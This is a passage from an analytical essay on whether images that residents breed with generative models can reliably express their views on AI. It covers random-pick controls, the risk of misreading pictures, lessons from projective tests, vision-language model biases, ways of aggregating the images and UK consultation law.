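3. Two children of the same parent are also separated by two steps at right angles, so they lie about 6.8 × √2, or 10 units, apart.

The nine images on the last screen are therefore much more like each other than like the image the run began with. Anyone who looked through the record would see the starting image change and settle into variations on a theme, as if somebody had known what they wanted.

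The images in the resident's session would grow more alike even if the computer made her picks at random. She began with nine unrelated images and mixed two parents each round. With random picks and the same mutations and coin-toss crossover, two images on the first screen would typically be 32 units apart, falling to 25 on the second screen, 20 on the third and 14 on the last. This happens because any two children take about half their numbers from the same parent. An official could easily mistake the growing similarity for a resident making up her mind.

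A real preference affects the final image, but it accounts for only a small part of the total change. Suppose, for simplicity, that one direction in the latent space controls how many machines a picture shows, and that a resident always picks the child with the fewest. With one parent per round, the best of nine random mutations in that direction is on average about 1.5 times the typical size, so her picks move the image roughly 0.45 units toward fewer machines each round, or 4.5 units in ten rounds. Random picks would usually leave the image within about one unit of its starting point in that direction. But her preference would increase the image's total distance from the start only from 21.5 to 21.9 units, because most of that distance comes from random drift in all the other directions.

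An official who doesn't know which direction the resident cared about has to look for it, and may mistake a chance change for her preference. In a random run, the largest change among the 512 numbers is typically about 3 units. If the resident followed her preference in only half of the rounds and picked at random in the others, she would have moved the image about 2.2 units in her direction, so a search for the largest change would probably find a chance change instead. Longer sessions would help, because the effect of a steady preference grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the effect of chance grows only in proportion to its square root, but people get tired.

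The remedy is a random-pick control, like the one already run for Picbreeder. The city repeats the procedure a few hundred times with the same generator, instruction, starting screens, mutations and number of rounds, but the computer makes every pick at random, including the final image. People then describe a mix of these images and the residents' own without knowing which are which. This also guards against false positives like those in reverse correlation.

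If 30 of every 100 random-pick images show no machines, the absence of machines from "Home by five" needs no explanation. If only two of every 100 show none, an official has a reason to ask the resident about it. The comparison is more informative across many people. If 60 per cent of residents' images had no machines, compared with 30 per cent of the random ones, people's picks must account for the difference, though the reason could still be their taste in pictures.

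Experiments with an automated Picbreeder show that a good-looking image isn't proof that every choice behind it was deliberate. When Earle and colleagues replaced a quarter of the model's choices within a session with random ones, the archive covered everyday objects just as well (0.088 against 0.087) and became more varied. When they replaced all of those choices, the coverage score fell to 0.082, close to the 0.080 of a completely random run. A few recognisable or interesting forms still appeared, because the model continued to rate images and choose which published one to start from. Choosing the starting image can therefore steer the results a little even when the later choices are random.

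A random-pick control accounts for the generator's habits, the starting screens and chance. It doesn't account for beauty or fatigue, because a computer picking at random neither favors attractive images nor gets tired. To check for the effect of beauty, the city could add runs in which a reward model such as PickScore picks the images it predicts people in general would like best. If those runs also end in quiet evening streets with people around a table, the resident's picture may show only that she likes what most people like.

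## How can a finished image be misread as a view on AI?

Suppose a resident's picture passes all these checks. Neither random picks nor a reward model produces anything like it, and she reaches much the same picture from three different starting points. It shows a green town with low houses, fruit trees along the pavement, a stream, people on foot and no visible machines. The picture very probably reflects something about her, but an official still has to work out what, and there are at least five possible explanations.

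| What the green town could mean | What a city that believed this might do |
|---|---|
| She wants to halt AI | Stop buying AI systems and refuse permits for data centres |
| She wants AI that stays out of sight | Buy more AI for the power grid and the clinic, but keep robots and screens off the street |
| She loves gardens | Plant trees and leave its AI policy alone |
| She expects AI companies to collapse | Prepare for services that lose their suppliers |
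| She found the picture striking | Nothing |

If the city confuses the first two, it will do nearly the opposite of what she wants.

Suppose, in a hypothetical group of 100 residents, that 30 want to halt AI and 15 of them breed a green town without machines. Of the other 70, 21 breed one too, for other reasons. Then 15 of the 36 green towns, or 42 per cent, come from people who want to halt AI. A green town therefore raises the chance that its maker wants a halt from 30 to 42 per cent, but an official who took every green town as a call for a halt would be wrong more often than right.

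### Wanted, expected, feared or interesting

People can pick the same picture because they want what it shows, expect it, fear it or find it interesting. Some pictures that Chambers's students generated show how hard it is to tell these reasons apart. One had corn bobbing in water to the horizon, beside giant towers shaped like corn cobs. Chambers calls it bizarre, but the students meant it as a utopia in which farmers grow fuel without using up land. Another utopia showed a boy absorbing knowledge through his ears from books circling his head. It reminded Chambers of an 1890s French illustration of schoolchildren wearing helmets connected to a machine fed with books. An official who saw either picture without an explanation could easily take it for a warning.

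The green town could also be a warning. Someone who fears that AI will wreck the economy might imagine people growing their own food because the shops have closed. The instruction to show a future "that you would want to live in" makes this less likely, but if a resident forgets it by the sixth round, no one can tell from her picture that she did.

The problem gets worse when a city asks about the risks of AI. Suppose the instruction is to show what worries you most, and the first screen includes a burning city under a swarm of drones and a man at a kitchen table reading a letter that refuses him a loan. The burning city is more gripping, so a resident may choose it even if she thinks a loan refusal is far more likely. Its offspring fill the next screen, and after ten rounds she has a spectacular picture of a war. Officials might then rank autonomous weapons as the public's top concern, although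 Americans in Anthropic's survey worried most about losing jobs, which makes a much duller picture. Other residents will avoid the burning city because they can't bear to look at it, so their final images may understate how much they worry about war.

The city could ask the resident for three pictures, showing a future she wants, one she expects and one she fears. This would take three times as long, and she might still pick whatever caught her eye.

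### What a picture can't show

Even a resident who picks carefully can't express a view that has no visible form. The green town doesn't show who owns the clinic's software, who pays for its mistakes or whether an independent laboratory tested it, and these are some of the main questions AI policy has to settle.

The students' corn has the same problem, as Chambers found when she showed the picture to her father, a physicist who had worked on making fuel from corn in the 1970s. He thought it was misleading because it suggested that the fuel would come from edible corn instead of waste. In his research, the process could yield more energy than it used if producers burned waste or switchgrass to run it, but many planned to burn coal. He and his own father also designed distilleries that small farms could run to compete with large companies. A picture of a cornfield doesn't show what the distillery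 burns or who owns it.

Chambers quotes the critic Roland Meyer, who objects to the idea that "politics can be reduced to its immediately visible effects". Breeding images encourages this idea because residents can choose only among visible effects.

An artist can represent a rule with a symbol, such as scales or a judge's gavel. Issak and colleagues point out that people largely understand ethics through signs like these. But a gavel in front of a hospital could mean that patients may sue, that a court has closed the hospital or that the building is up for auction. If viewers need a sentence to tell them which is meant, that sentence could state the rule without the gavel.

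Probability is even harder to convey, because each picture shows one outcome and not how likely it is. Two residents might both want the green town, but one would accept a 1 in 100 chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the way there, while the other would accept no more than 1 in a million. They could breed identical pictures, yet they would disagree about almost every rule for testing powerful AI systems. A grid of 100 small towns with one in ruins would show the first resident's limit, but showing the second's would take a million towns.

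### A taste and a judgement

The five readings differ partly in what kind of attitude they take the picture to express. *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* explains Sagoff's distinction between preferences and values in terms of reasons. A preference is a fact about what somebody wants for herself, and she doesn't have to justify it. A value judgement is a claim about what is right or good, so other people can dispute it and ask for her reasons.

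The article gives the example of a river that a factory might pollute. One person wants the water clean because he enjoys looking at it. Another thinks polluting it would be wrong, whether or not she ever goes there. Both would choose a photograph of the clean river. Similarly, one resident may breed the green town because she would enjoy walking through it, and another because she thinks no city should watch its people with machines. Only the second has made a judgement about AI that her neighbours could argue with, but the picture does not show which resident bred it.

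Sagoff thinks this mistake is common in economics. In *Four Dogmas of Environmental Economics*, he rejects the assumptions that people's choices, particularly in markets, reveal their preferences and that people always choose what they expect to benefit them (Sagoff, 1994). A review of one of his later books, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives his example of people who want to save whales because of moral and aesthetic judgements, not because they hope to get pleasure from whales. Since he counts some aesthetic judgements as values, an official can't dismiss the green town just because its maker cares about beauty. She may believe that a decent city owes its people trees.

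Sagoff imagines a court that asks jurors which verdict they would prefer before they have heard any evidence, to show why adding up preferences is the wrong way to settle some questions. *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* adds that such a court seems absurd because a trial has rules about which considerations count. A decision about who pays when medical software harms a patient also has relevant considerations, such as who could have prevented the harm, and a hundred images of green towns would contribute nothing to it.

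The article argues that protecting nature and enjoying what people can buy are both values the culture shares, and that people have to settle the conflict between them as citizens. It disagrees here with Sagoff, who sees the conflict as one between a selfish consumer and a public-spirited citizen inside each person. If the article is right, the city shouldn't dismiss a resident's wish for convenience or for gardens as mere taste. It should ask what she thinks the city ought to do when her wish conflicts with something else, and she can't answer that by picking another picture.

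### Readers who find what they expect

Officials also bring their own ideas to a picture. In 1967 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman studied a test in which patients draw people and a clinician looks for signs of their problems. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) reports that 91 per cent of the clinicians the Chapmans asked said unusual eyes in a drawing were a sign of a suspicious person, and 82 per cent said a large head was a sign of intelligence. Many earlier studies had found no such connections.

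The Chapmans then showed drawings to students who had no clinical training. They attached statements about the artist to each drawing, for example that he was suspicious of other people, and made sure that no statement appeared more often with one kind of drawing than with another. The students still reported the same connections as the clinicians. Suspicion makes people think of eyes, so they saw a link between the two that wasn't in the drawings. The Chapmans got a similar result with inkblots two years later.

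People associate rejecting technology with gardens in much the same way. An official who expects opponents of AI to breed green towns will probably find that they do, even if people's pictures are unrelated to their views. Suppose 50 of 100 residents breed green towns, and 64 per cent of all residents think AI is developing too fast, the share that the AP-NORC Center found among Americans. If there is no relation, about 32 of the 50 who bred green towns will hold that view, and each will seem to support the official's theory. About 32 of the other 50 will hold it too, but he will notice this only if he counts them.

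Training may not protect against this. In a 1976 study that Watts and colleagues describe, undergraduates saw false connections between the scales of a personality questionnaire and six of ten descriptions of behaviour. Graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw them for nine.

A reader's feelings can also lead them to misread an image. In a 1989 experiment, women looked at slides of snakes or spiders, mushrooms and flowers, each followed by an electric shock, a tone or nothing. Shocks were equally common after every kind of slide, but women with a strong fear of snakes or spiders overestimated how often shocks had followed the pictures they feared. An official who is frightened of AI may similarly overestimate the fear in residents' pictures, and an enthusiast may underestimate it.

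### A century of reading inkblots

The drawing test is a "projective" test. Such tests give people an ambiguous picture or an open task and assume that their responses reveal their personality. The tester then reasons back from the response to the person, as Takagi hoped to do with bred images. The Szondi test, which psychologists discredited long ago, was similar to the session in the library. People looked at photographs of psychiatric patients and picked those they liked most and least. Testers assumed that people identify with the disorder they are most prone to, so if someone liked a photograph of a manic patient, testers inferred a tendency to mania.

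The best-known projective test is the Rorschach, in which people say what they see in ten inkblots. In 2000, Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, reviewed the research on it, and several of the problems they found would also affect a city that reads pictures:

- Readers often disagreed. In one careful study, two trained scorers fell short of the usual standard of agreement (0.85) on about half of the scores. On an index of schizophrenia they reached only 0.45 and 0.56 in two groups of people.
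- The test made ordinary people look ill. About one in six of 123 adults who were not patients scored in the pathological range on the same index.
- The scores had an average correlation of about 0.30 with other evidence about the person, which accounts for 9 per cent of the variation. Even this is probably too high, because researchers are less likely to publish failures.
- Psychologists who already had other information about a person almost never judged better after they also received the Rorschach results. In several studies they judged worse.

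The last problem matters most for added validity. The Rorschach did add validity in some cases. For example, one index of disordered thinking improved predictions of later psychotic symptoms. But for most purposes a psychologist could have skipped the test, which takes two to three hours to give, score and interpret.

In *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, Woike and McAdams call the review slanted, especially in its treatment of the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), in which people make up stories about ambiguous scenes. Joni Mihura and her colleagues later examined the evidence for 65 Rorschach scores one by one. *The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (2013) reports good or excellent support for 30 and little or no support, or no relevant research, for 25. The best-supported scores mostly concerned how people perceive and think.

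The critics, including all three who wrote the 2000 review, partly changed their minds. In *A second look at the validity of widely used Rorschach indices* (2015), they accept that four groups of scores are related to cognitive ability and disordered thinking. According to Mihura, Meyer and colleagues in *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses*, they also withdrew their call for psychologists to stop using the test. The two sides went on arguing about unpublished studies.

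So people can learn something from responses to ambiguous pictures, but this took decades of research with the same ten inkblots, written scoring rules, and results from large groups for comparison. Residents who breed images each see a different set, and there are no scoring rules for interpreting an image of, for example, a green town.

The test's defenders also give the city little encouragement when they describe its uses. *Clarifying Sound and Suspect Use of the Rorschach in Forensic Mental Health* (de Ruiter, Giromini and colleagues, 2023) argues that tasks like the Rorschach can reveal characteristics people are unaware of, but are generally not helpful for assessing attitudes and beliefs they consciously hold, which are better assessed by asking. The 2013 review is consistent with this. It found that Rorschach scores had an average correlation of 0.27 with outside evidence such as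 diagnoses, but only 0.08 with what people said about themselves.

A worthless method would produce a correlation near zero, like the second figure. Someone who believes in tacit preferences might still welcome that result, because a method that uncovers unspoken values shouldn't just repeat what people say. Rorschach researchers could use diagnoses and other people's observations to tell a worthless method from a revealing one, but a city has no equivalent for a resident's values about AI.

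Bred pictures do have one advantage over inkblots, because the resident knows what the official is asking about. The official only has to infer a view about the future from a picture of a future, which is a smaller step than a psychologist takes in inferring a personality from a bat seen in an inkblot.

### When a model reads the pictures

A city with thousands of pictures would probably use a vision-language model to interpret them. The model can apply the same instructions to every picture, whereas a person may get bored, but it too may have learned to associate greenery with rejecting technology.

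*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) presents a way to find such associations using a version of Gibbs Sampling with People. A model takes the person's place and chooses between two pictures instead of moving a slider. For example, it might pick the more trustworthy of two generated faces that differ only in how much they smile. The next comparison starts from the chosen face and varies a different feature.

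Cherep and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL with 23 words, and each model completed ten runs of 2,000 choices for each word. Across the four models, glasses were the strongest cue for an intelligent, hardworking or serious face. All four also tended to choose against faces with more of a feature labelled "East Asian" when choosing attractive, trustworthy, intelligent or hardworking people. The preferences looked weaker when the models instead judged pictures in which only one slider moved, so a few direct questions to a model might not reveal them.

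Agreement between the models depended on the subject. When they judged whether photographs were authentic or manipulated, correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.42 to 0.69. For words about art, such as "beautiful" and "cheap", they ranged from 0.07 to 0.30. "Wants less AI" has no clear visual sign, so agreement on it would probably be closer to that for "cheap" than for "manipulated", and a city could get different results if it switched models.

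Agreement among the models would not prove them right either. They may all have learned from the same sort of pictures that intelligent people wear glasses. Similarly, the raters in Rafner and colleagues' study could all agree about a picture and still be wrong about what its maker meant.

The study didn't include pictures of the future, newer models may behave differently, and the results depend on what the generator can draw. But a city could run the same procedure on the model it plans to use. It could have the model repeatedly choose which picture better shows "a town that has rejected AI", with sliders for greenery, sunlight and the age of the buildings. If the model keeps choosing pictures with more trees, the city will know that the model's readings of green towns come partly from that association. It would be safer to have the model count trees, people and machines, which an official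 can check by eye, and let residents explain their own reasons.

### Asking the maker

The simplest way to find out what the green town means is to ask the person who made it, and a short caption can be enough. "We finally switched it off" suggests that she wants to halt AI, while "The buses drive themselves and you can hear the birds" suggests that she wants it out of sight. When the students explained their corn, they also accepted that some of the life in the water would "die out", a trade-off that the picture did not show and that an official could discuss with them.

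Captions can also mislead, because people may write them to fit an image they have already chosen. Chambers's students adjusted their stories to fit the pictures they already had, and the people in Hall and colleagues' experiment argued for opinions they had never given. A resident who picked the green town for its light may later notice that it has no machines and write a caption about that.

An interviewer can learn more about what a resident means by her picture, provided he doesn't suggest the answer. If he begins with "So you don't want any machines?", she may agree out of politeness. He could first ask her what is happening in the picture, and then add facts it leaves out, such as that software runs the town's clinic and power grid from a building just outside the frame. Somebody who wants to halt AI should then like the town less, while somebody who wants AI out of sight may say this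 is what she had in mind. Somebody who just loves gardens probably won't care. He could also ask her to choose between a leafy town with delivery robots and a grey one without them.

These questions would reveal a good deal about her views on AI, but they are ordinary interview questions, and he could describe both towns to her in words. The picture might still help in smaller ways. It gives them something specific to talk about, and she may notice that the town has no school and realise that she cares about who teaches the children. It may also show something her caption leaves out, such as that everybody in it is old, and the interviewer can ask whether she meant that.

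The picture could also mislead officials. Psychologists sometimes made worse judgments when they had Rorschach results in addition to other information. Similarly, an official who has read a clear caption may misunderstand the maker's view because of a vivid detail that the generator happened to add. The city could test this by giving one group of officials only the captions and another group the captions with the pictures, then asking both to predict how the makers answered a few questions about AI. If the second group does no better, any benefit from the pictures must have come from helping residents write better captions.

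## Can many people's images be combined into a public view?

Even if council officials read every picture correctly, they would still have to combine the pictures into a public view. Suppose 100 residents each breed a picture, and 60 show a village without machines while 40 show a dense, automated city. The council could combine them in four ways, with different results.

| Method | What happens | Likely result |
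|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The computer averages the genes of all 100 pictures | A suburb between the two |
| Voting | Residents vote on the finished pictures | One village, unless its supporters split their votes |
| Grouping | Software sorts similar pictures together | A typical village (60 people) and a typical city (40 people) |
| Shared breeding | Everyone rates the same set, and the best-rated pictures breed | Only villages |

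### Averaging the genes

Averaging works worst when people disagree. If half the residents want the village and half want the city, the midpoint may be a suburb with a few delivery robots, which nobody chose. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, notes that the midpoint between two images can also contain features found in neither.

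The average also fails for a mathematical reason when there are many people. Suppose each picture comes from a latent vector of 512 random numbers with an average of 0 and a typical size of 1.

1. The squares of the 512 numbers add up to about 512, so each vector has a length of about √512, or 22.6.
2. When the computer averages 100 unrelated vectors, positive and negative numbers mostly cancel. The typical size of each number falls to 1/√100, or 0.1.
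3. The squares now add up to about 512 × 0.01, or 5.12, so the average has a length of only about 2.3.

Averaging just two vectors is enough to cause problems. *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (2017) shows that the squared length of a midpoint is only about half the usual value, which gives a length of 16 here. Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, averaged the vectors of up to 96 pictures of tree frogs. The results soon looked washed out and lost most of their detail.

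In other generators, a short vector gives a clear picture that has little to do with the people who contributed to it. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) found that pushing the vector's numbers towards zero brought pictures closer to the generator's most typical output. StyleGAN turns its input into a second list of numbers, and when its developers moved that list towards the average for many inputs, every face converged on the same "mean" face. If residents disagree enough for their vectors to cancel out, the council may see the generator's default picture, which would be the same whatever the residents disagreed about.

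Multiplying the average by 10 restores its length, but Landolsi and Kahl show that this also multiplies any small bias the vectors share by 10. Their frog images still degraded when they averaged many pictures and rescaled the result. They got better results by treating the shared bias separately. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) found that the right length isn't enough, because a vector also has to resemble a random sample in other ways. Their correction removed unrealistic headlights from a blend of three cars.

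These repairs make the picture sharper but no more representative. A stretched average of 100 unrelated vectors lies about 30.4 units from each of them, while two unrelated vectors are about 32 units apart. The "public" picture is therefore hardly closer to each resident's own picture than to a stranger's.

Averaging is better at finding what everyone shares. If all 100 residents move their images 4.5 units towards fewer machines, the average keeps the whole 4.5 units, while the unrelated differences shrink to about 2.3. But a feature that came from a shared first screen would survive averaging too. And if 50 residents move 4.5 units towards fewer machines and 50 move the same distance towards more, the average is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared about machines.

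### Voting on finished pictures

A vote avoids these problems because the winner is a picture that somebody made. However, the smaller side can win. Suppose 60 people want a village and divide their votes equally among six pictures of villages, so each picture gets 10. If the other 40 people divide theirs equally between two pictures of cities, each gets 20, and a city wins although most people wanted a village. This is an old problem with elections, but image breeding makes it worse by producing many pictures that are nearly the same.

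A picture can also gain votes because it is already popular. Suppose two pictures start with one vote each. A website shows each visitor one of them, chosen with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far, and the visitor votes for it. Although visitors like both pictures equally, there is a 50 per cent chance that one of them will end up with more than three quarters of the votes. An official would probably mistake that for a clear public preference.

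Electric Sheep, a screensaver that breeds abstract animations, has a similar feedback loop. Users vote with their keyboards, and according to the project description, *Electric Sheep*, popular animations live longer and are more likely to reproduce. That gives people more chances to see them and vote for them again.

In *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver*, the project's creator, Draves (2005), reported statistics from 11 weeks of operation and concluded that the system mainly amplified its users' creativity and did less to optimise what the votes rewarded. Users could design animations by hand and add them to the population, so a successful line of animations may owe more to one skilled designer than to the voters. Draves (2013), in *Gen 244*, puts the project's size at 450,000, but that figure counts computers and people together, so it doesn't show how many people voted.

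### Breeding one shared population

Picbreeder and Artbreeder let each user take a published image in a new direction, so disagreements can survive as separate branches. In shared breeding, everyone's ratings affect the same population of images, so the computer needs a rule for choosing which images become parents.

The best-known experiment of this kind used music. In DarwinTunes, which Robert MacCallum, Armand Leroi and colleagues published in 2012, members of the public rated eight-second loops of electronic sound. New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* describes the procedure:

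1. The computer mated two random loops and bred their descendants for 100 rounds without listeners, to get a starting population of up to 100.
2. People on the internet heard loops in random order and rated them from 1 to 5, without knowing how others had rated them.
3. When 20 loops had ratings, the ten most popular formed pairs and had four offspring per pair. The offspring replaced all 20.

By the time of publication, 6,931 people had given 85,533 ratings over 2,513 rounds. Ratings from different months are hard to compare because listeners may get used to the music or become more generous, so the researchers had people rate 2,000 loops drawn at random from the experiment's whole history. The loops became more appealing for the first 500 to 600 rounds and then stopped improving.

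Software measurements of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity showed the same pattern. The researchers also bred control populations without ratings. By round 100, the rated loops had much clearer chords and more complex rhythms than the controls, so the listeners' choices had made a difference.

MacCallum thinks the improvement stopped because random mixing broke up good combinations. For example, a loop could inherit two basslines and no tune. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* gives another possible reason, that mutation easily spoils complex music. Pictures could have the same problem. The long table in "Home by five" matters because people are eating at it, but a child of that picture might inherit the table without the people.

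In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, Hall and Yaman (2024) tried shared breeding with images from a GAN trained on 81,444 artworks. In each of 25 rounds, five people rated 15 images from 1 to 10 by how much they liked them. An image's average rating set its chance of becoming a parent.

Another 31 people then compared ten of the best images from the whole run with random images from the same generator. They preferred the bred images 60 per cent of the time. When a computer model of beauty had supplied the ratings instead, people preferred the results 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

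The five raters' choices led to pictures that strangers liked somewhat better, but breeding may not explain all of the improvement. The ten winners came from about 375 images. If the five had rated 375 random images and kept their favourites, strangers would probably also have preferred those to other random images. The average rating rose during the run, but the raters knew which round they were in and, unlike in DarwinTunes, nobody rated the images again in mixed order.

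Some results also suggest that the raters wanted variety. When two images were too similar, the program replaced one with a completely new image, and 14 of these 17 new images scored above the average for their round. A city that saw a new kind of picture gain votes might mistake boredom with the old ones for a shift in opinion.

### Shared values or shared taste?

The participants in these experiments rated what they liked, so the gains are evidence of shared taste. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a review of research on how music changes, notes that the DarwinTunes loops moved towards harmonies and rhythms common in Western pop, and concludes that listeners seem to have chosen on aesthetic grounds. Similarly, if a thousand residents together bred an image of a sunny street, it might show only that they all like the look of sunshine.

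Some of the agreement may come from the image generator rather than from voters' choices. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber's *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution* (2012), a reply to the DarwinTunes paper, describes experiments in which people learned an artificial language and passed it on to the next learner. The languages took on basic properties of real ones without any selection, because learners changed them in similar ways. Claidière and his colleagues argue that frequent changes that tend in one direction can shape the result more than selection does. An image generator that tends to produce glowing towers could likewise fill a bred population with them, even if voters are indifferent to them.

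A control run with random choices can help show how much of a change comes from the breeding program rather than from people's choices. Sidorov, Hawkins and colleagues (2014), in *µTunes*, bred 100 melodies for 45 rounds using about 7,000 choices between pairs, and repeated the process with coin tosses in place of choices. When listeners chose, the melodies became simpler and their rhythms more varied. The rhythms also became more varied with coin tosses, because of a flaw in how the program cut and joined melodies. Without the coin-toss run, the researchers would have credited listeners with too much of the change.

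A taste that many people share may still belong to only part of the public. In *Experimental evolution of music styles using automatic composition models* (Nakamura, Kaneko and colleagues, 2023), about 70 students chose between melodies written by 50 competing computer models. Each new model blended the settings of three parents, so without selection the population would have drifted towards the average of all the original models. By the 11th round, only six family lines were left. In a later test with the general public, the most popular model did significantly better than the average one, which is another reason not to assume that people want the average.

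But listeners who had studied harmony preferred different family lines from those who had not. A single winner would have hidden this difference.

A compromise can also succeed because nobody objects to it. Cokemachineglow's *Jericho* quotes MacCallum saying that the DarwinTunes loops "didn't offend anyone but didn't really move anyone, either". That may be fine for background music, but a picture of a pleasant park with no visible technology could win in the same way without helping the council decide whether software should choose who gets a hospital bed.

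### How minority views disappear

Shared breeding can, in one round, eliminate the pictures a large minority wants. Suppose the 60 residents who want villages rate every village 5 and every city 1, while the other 40 do the opposite. Villages then average 3.4 and cities 2.6. If a screen has 12 villages and 8 cities, and the ten best-rated pictures become parents, as in DarwinTunes, all ten parents are villages.

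A less strict selection rule only delays this. If each picture's chance of breeding is proportional to its average rating, the share of cities falls from 40 per cent to about 34 per cent after one round and about 4 per cent after ten, ignoring pictures that mix the two. The final screen would make it look as if people had agreed when they had not.

A small minority's views can vanish even if nobody votes against them. When the computer picks parent images at random and adds no new ones, one family line eventually takes over. The chance that this line comes from a particular group equals that group's share of the starting images, so a view that appears in 3 of 15 pictures has an 80 per cent chance of dying out through luck alone.

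Average ratings also hide how strongly people disagree. In Hall and Yaman's experiment, five people gave one image ratings ranging from 1 to 10. Ratings of 10, 10, 10, 1 and 1 average 6.4, as do ratings of 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7. The computer therefore treats an image that three people love and two hate the same as one that everyone finds mildly acceptable.

### Who votes, and how often

An online vote reflects the people who take part. An article in The Conversation argues that the internet users who rated DarwinTunes biased it towards Western popular music, and so did the software that measured its chords. The article suggests repeating the experiment with listeners from other musical cultures.

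A pollster who gets too few answers from older people can give their answers more weight afterwards. This also works for pictures that residents breed separately, provided enough older people take part. It doesn't work when residents breed one shared population of pictures, because each round depends on the one before. If a picture of a village was dropped in the third round because too few older residents took part, nobody can work out which pictures would have descended from it.

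Early voters also have more influence than late ones, because late voters can choose only among the lines of images that have survived. If a council opened its website to schools in the first week and to everyone else in the second, the pupils might decide which futures the adults could see.

A small organised group could easily sway the result. DarwinTunes averaged only about 34 ratings per round, or 1.7 per loop, so one person's opinion could often decide whether a loop bred. If 20 campaigners had given 50 ratings each, their 1,000 ratings would have been just over 1 per cent of the total, but enough to fill 29 rounds. If those were the first 29, the campaigners could have shaped all the later loops.

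Hiding the totals and showing pictures in random order, as DarwinTunes did with its loops, makes it harder to promote one picture. But people can still give low marks to every picture with a robot in it, and a company that sells delivery robots could ask its staff to give those pictures high marks. Limiting each verified resident to the same number of ratings would help, though identity checks may discourage some people from taking part.

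### Grouping pictures and grouping statements

Grouping the pictures keeps minority views visible. The software measures how similar the finished pictures are, sorts them into groups, and reports how many people made the pictures in each. It can represent a group with an actual picture from near its centre instead of a washed-out average. Sidorov and colleagues did this with melodies, publishing the one closest to the centre of each of four clusters.

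The groups depend on how the software measures similarity. If it compares mostly colour, it will put a green village with a green city full of robots, but if it compares whether images contain machines, it will put the village with a crowded old town that has none. The analyst also chooses how many groups to make, and five unusual pictures among 100 can easily end up inside a larger group. Even people whose images form a tidy group of green towns may have opposite views on AI.

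Polis can describe each group of like-minded voters using written statements that its members supported. A resident who reads that her group wants a doctor to make every medical decision can object. If the city instead summarizes her group's view with a picture of a clinic, she can say that it doesn't look like hers, but she can't tell what opinion the city has attributed to her.

*The urban right to AI* describes a project in Montréal that combined images with criteria stated in words. Community organisations spent two years reducing 634 concepts for public spaces to six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. The project then used people's preferences to adjust an image generator. It treated neutral answers and remaining disagreement as evidence that a criterion was ambiguous or contested, instead of averaging them out.

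Written criteria lose information too, since people who agree that safety matters may disagree about whether cameras provide it. But they can discover this disagreement by asking each other what they mean by "safety".

A city could also let residents vote on each other's pictures, group the residents by their votes, and ask each group to write and approve a sentence about what its pictures have in common. People who made similar pictures for different reasons could split into different groups, and a small group could insist on its own sentence. The council would rely mainly on the sentences and use the pictures as illustrations.

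## How should such a consultation be designed and tested?

If a council works from sentences its residents have approved, it can also reply to those sentences, which is hard to do with a picture. This matters because a public body that runs an official consultation takes on obligations to the people who respond.

### What a council owes its respondents

British courts judge whether a consultation was fair by the Gunning principles, which take their name from a 1985 case. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014) restates them:

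1. The authority consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It gives enough reasons for people to consider the proposal and respond intelligently.
3. It allows adequate time for this.
4. It conscientiously takes the responses into account when it decides.

Haringey, a London borough, failed to give people enough information when it consulted them in 2012 on council tax relief. Central funding for the relief was being cut, and the council proposed to pass the cut on to claimants below pension age. Its questionnaire asked only how to share out the reduction. The consultation document didn't mention that the council could instead raise council tax, spend less on services or use its reserves, and only about 20 of the 1,287 responses suggested other ways to fill the gap. The court unanimously found the consultation unlawful but did not order a new one. Lord Reed, one of the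 judges, held that people needed an outline of the realistic alternatives to take part meaningfully.

With nine pictures, the city could easily repeat Haringey's mistake. If every clinic on the first screen has a robot at the desk, a resident can't pick one without a robot, and she may not realise that the city could choose not to use them. The pictures also don't explain the city's reasons. Care England's *Moseley v Haringey LB* (2022) points out that members of the public may need more specific and detailed information than technical experts. The city would therefore have to give residents a page of text on its options, their costs and its reasons before showing them any images.

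The requirement to consult early is easier to meet, because people can breed pictures of the future before a city has any plan. They can also have enough time, provided the tablet doesn't rush them. The city could publish its information in advance and let residents come back over several weeks to change their picture or caption.

Taking the responses into account is harder, since officials first have to know what the maker of each picture wants. OECD's *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process* describes how Barcelona replied to 22 recommendations from a forum of 99 randomly selected young people. The city accepted 18, said it was already carrying out two, and explained why it rejected the other two. It couldn't have replied this way to people who had made 22 pictures of green towns. If each of them had approved a sentence saying what they wanted, the city could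 have answered the sentences, but then the pictures would have played little part.

The OECD's guidelines in *Ensuring quality of participation* go further than the Gunning principles. Under them, authorities should tell both participants and the wider public how they used the responses, publish people's data only with their consent, and let participants evaluate the process anonymously. A caption such as "My mother's ward, with nurses" contains personal information, even though a record of somebody's picks may seem harmless.

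### What each use would have to prove

A council may want the pictures for something other than a formal consultation. In 2025 the Court of Appeal, in *The National Council for Civil Liberties, R (on the application of)*, confirmed that public bodies have no general duty to consult, although earlier case law requires a body that chooses to consult to do it properly. The government had discussed new protest rules with police bodies but not with protesters. The court held that these discussions were ordinary engagement, not a formal consultation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Another twist in the consultation case law* explains that whether a process is a formal consultation depends on its purpose and character, and that asking the various people affected by a proposal for opinions for and against it may well count as one. A council therefore can't avoid its obligations just by calling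 the exercise a game. But if it has no proposal yet, the Gunning principles probably don't apply.

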